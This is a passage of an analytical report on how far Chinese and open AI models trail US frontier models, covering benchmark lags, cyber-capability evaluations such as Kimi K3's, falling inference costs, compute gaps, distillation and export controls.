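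These measured lags are too short because they usually start when outsiders can test a model rather than when its developer first had it. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public, and other companies use new models internally before they sell them.

### When the same lag hides a bigger gap

The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. On Epoch's index, models that do not reason at length improved by about 6 points a year, while reasoning models have improved by 14. A four-month lag therefore meant a gap of 2 points at the slower pace and means almost 5 at the faster one.

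A sudden jump by the leaders has the same effect. yaroslavvb (2026) calculated in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index by the ranking company Artificial Analysis, had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. By then the best closed model had scored 60. CAISI's tests of V4 Pro also allow a comparison of models of the same age, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before V4 Pro came out. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) were about 14 times as high as V4 Pro's.

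Newspapers often report a percentage gap in scores instead, which is even harder to interpret. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9% in May and 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. These percentages shrink automatically as both sides approach the top of a test, and they grow when somebody adds harder questions. GLM-5.3 scored about 5% less than Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to figures in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Later in the year, after Artificial Analysis had revised the index and new American models had come out, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28%.

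### Did a Chinese model match Mythos?

In June 2026, Andrew Strait of AISI estimated that open models were five to seven months behind the leading models. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a warning that open models could soon have hacking abilities like those of Mythos. If a Chinese model had matched Mythos by July, the lag in hacking ability would have been only about three months.

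The obvious candidate was Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world for general ability when it came out in July. The British and American institutes tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on the test of exploiting browser flaws. CAISI had recorded 57% for Mythos Preview earlier that month. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2% in the joint test. They took full control of the target program in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

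The claim that a Chinese model had matched Mythos in hacking was therefore wrong about Kimi K3, and even more wrong about GLM-5.2, which did worse. A later model could still match Mythos. In August, Z.ai reported big gains in hacking for GLM-5.3 and delayed publishing the weights because of the risk, but those results came from its own tests.

In a simulated attack on a company network with known weaknesses and no defenders, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Kimi K3 is still dangerous, because an attacker can run an open model as often as they like and doesn't need every attempt to succeed.

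### How fast a given capability gets cheaper

Followers often offer an old capability at a much lower price. In March 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the price per token of models reaching a given test score had been falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. Customers may save less than this because newer models reason at greater length and can use many more tokens on the same task. Later that year, in *The Price of Progress*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured the cost of running whole tests and found that the cost of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms.

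The two measures also give different results for individual models. DeepSeek charged $3.48 for a million tokens of V4 Pro's output, less than the $4.50 that OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability. But DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for most input. CAISI found that on tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the test.

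AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The difference was much larger between Opus 4.5, at $12.50, and V4 Pro, at $0.28. Better engineering alone can't explain a 45-fold fall in five months, and some of it probably reflects how much profit each company wants to make. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, although it didn't run the open models on the developers' own services.

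All these figures are for using a finished model. The lag formula depends on the compute needed to train one, which can fall at a different rate.

### What the lag implies about compute

Running the lag formula backwards gives the compute gap that would produce each measured lag. If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a four-month lag implies a gap of about 1.8-fold (the cube root of 6), meaning the follower had a little over half the leader's compute. An eight-month lag implies a 3.3-fold gap, and a ten-month lag implies a 4.5-fold gap.

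These gaps are far smaller than the roughly 25-fold gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's output for 2026, even on McGuire's generous assumptions about Huawei. That gap should produce a lag of almost 22 months if the follower's compute stays constant, or about 16 months if it doubles every year. With constant compute, the lag would be only eight months if training requirements fell 125-fold a year, a rate nobody has claimed.

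Part of the mismatch arises because Huawei's output excludes the imported, smuggled and rented chips that Schneider counted when he estimated a 10- to 13-fold gap in total computing power. On the same assumptions, that gap implies a lag of 15 to 17 months with constant compute, or 11 to 12 months with doubling compute, which is still longer than the observed lag.

A country's total stock of chips is also a poor guide to how much computing goes into one model, because companies differ in the share of their computing they use for a single training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to experiments and other work, not to the final training of models it released.

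Comparing the training runs directly avoids this problem. According to Epoch AI's data, V4 Pro's training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and that of GPT-5, the model CAISI found it had matched, took 6.6 × 10²⁵. This roughly sevenfold gap implies a lag of about 13 months, but CAISI measured eight. If better methods alone explained the difference, training requirements would have to be falling about 18-fold a year.

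Distillation probably explains some of the difference, since it lets a follower use what the leader's compute produced. On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models in this way, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The accusation is not evidence of how many months the practice saves. Kimi K3's weakness in hacking is some evidence of distillation, which The Decoder also suggests as a possible reason for the weakness. Public versions of the leading American models block many hacking requests, so a company that trained a model on their answers would pass on less skill in hacking than in mathematics.

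The estimates of training compute may also be wrong. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. It estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 86 times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. If those figures are roughly right, some developers use compute so much more efficiently than others that the formula cannot predict the lag between any particular pair of models.

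Tests that overstate the abilities of trailing models explain much of the rest, at least for the shortest estimates. A lag of four months leaves 18 months to explain, while the lag measured by private tests leaves only 12 to 14. The short measured lags are therefore weak evidence that compute does not matter, and better evidence that a national chip shortage does not necessarily leave a country's best model equally short of chips.

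### Whether the lag will grow

The WeirdML team found that the lag has recently been growing, as the formula predicts when the leaders' compute grows faster than the followers'. AISI found that the lag in hacking has been shrinking, but its comparison ends with models that matched the American frontier of February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them as quickly.

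Late 2026 may provide a better test, because the United States tightened its rules on renting chips while American companies made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that open models, many of them Chinese, could fall as much as nine months behind, up from the three to six months Mozilla estimated in September. It cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and an Epoch AI estimate that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

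The nine-month forecast is a journalist's estimate, not the result of a model or survey. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it, because both took effect at about the same time and the American companies also released stronger models.

### What a few months are worth

For most military purposes, a lag of this length is short compared with the years armed forces take to adopt new technology, as the US Navy did with radio. In a 2026 report, translated in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the Center for a New American Security put China's lag at three to 12 months. It judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that limits on power and response time had kept them from wide deployment. An army with that problem would gain little from a slightly newer model. Cyber operations are an exception, because a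 military hacking unit can use a better model as soon as it can run one.

A few months can matter a great deal to people who defend computer networks. AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, as in the earlier example, a quarter will be left after four months and about 9% after seven. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), intelligence chiefs from the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June 2026 that AI was only months from dramatically speeding up cyber threats. The window helps only defenders who have access to the closed models and enough staff to act on what they find.

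A business that uses AI can often ignore the lag of Chinese models. GLM-5.3 scores 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and costs $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scores 63 and costs $2.34. A software company that needs the hardest jobs done reliably has more reason to pay the higher price, because Chinese models fall furthest behind on those jobs.

AI developers have little time to profit from a high rank. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September. A developer can still earn a lot by replacing its best model every few months, but to do so it must keep spending on chips and research.

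A lead might also allow time for caution. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that if democracies slow their AI development by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. On the estimates here, a pause much longer than six to ten months would use up the whole lead. This assumes that Chinese companies would keep improving at the same pace with fewer new American models to learn from.
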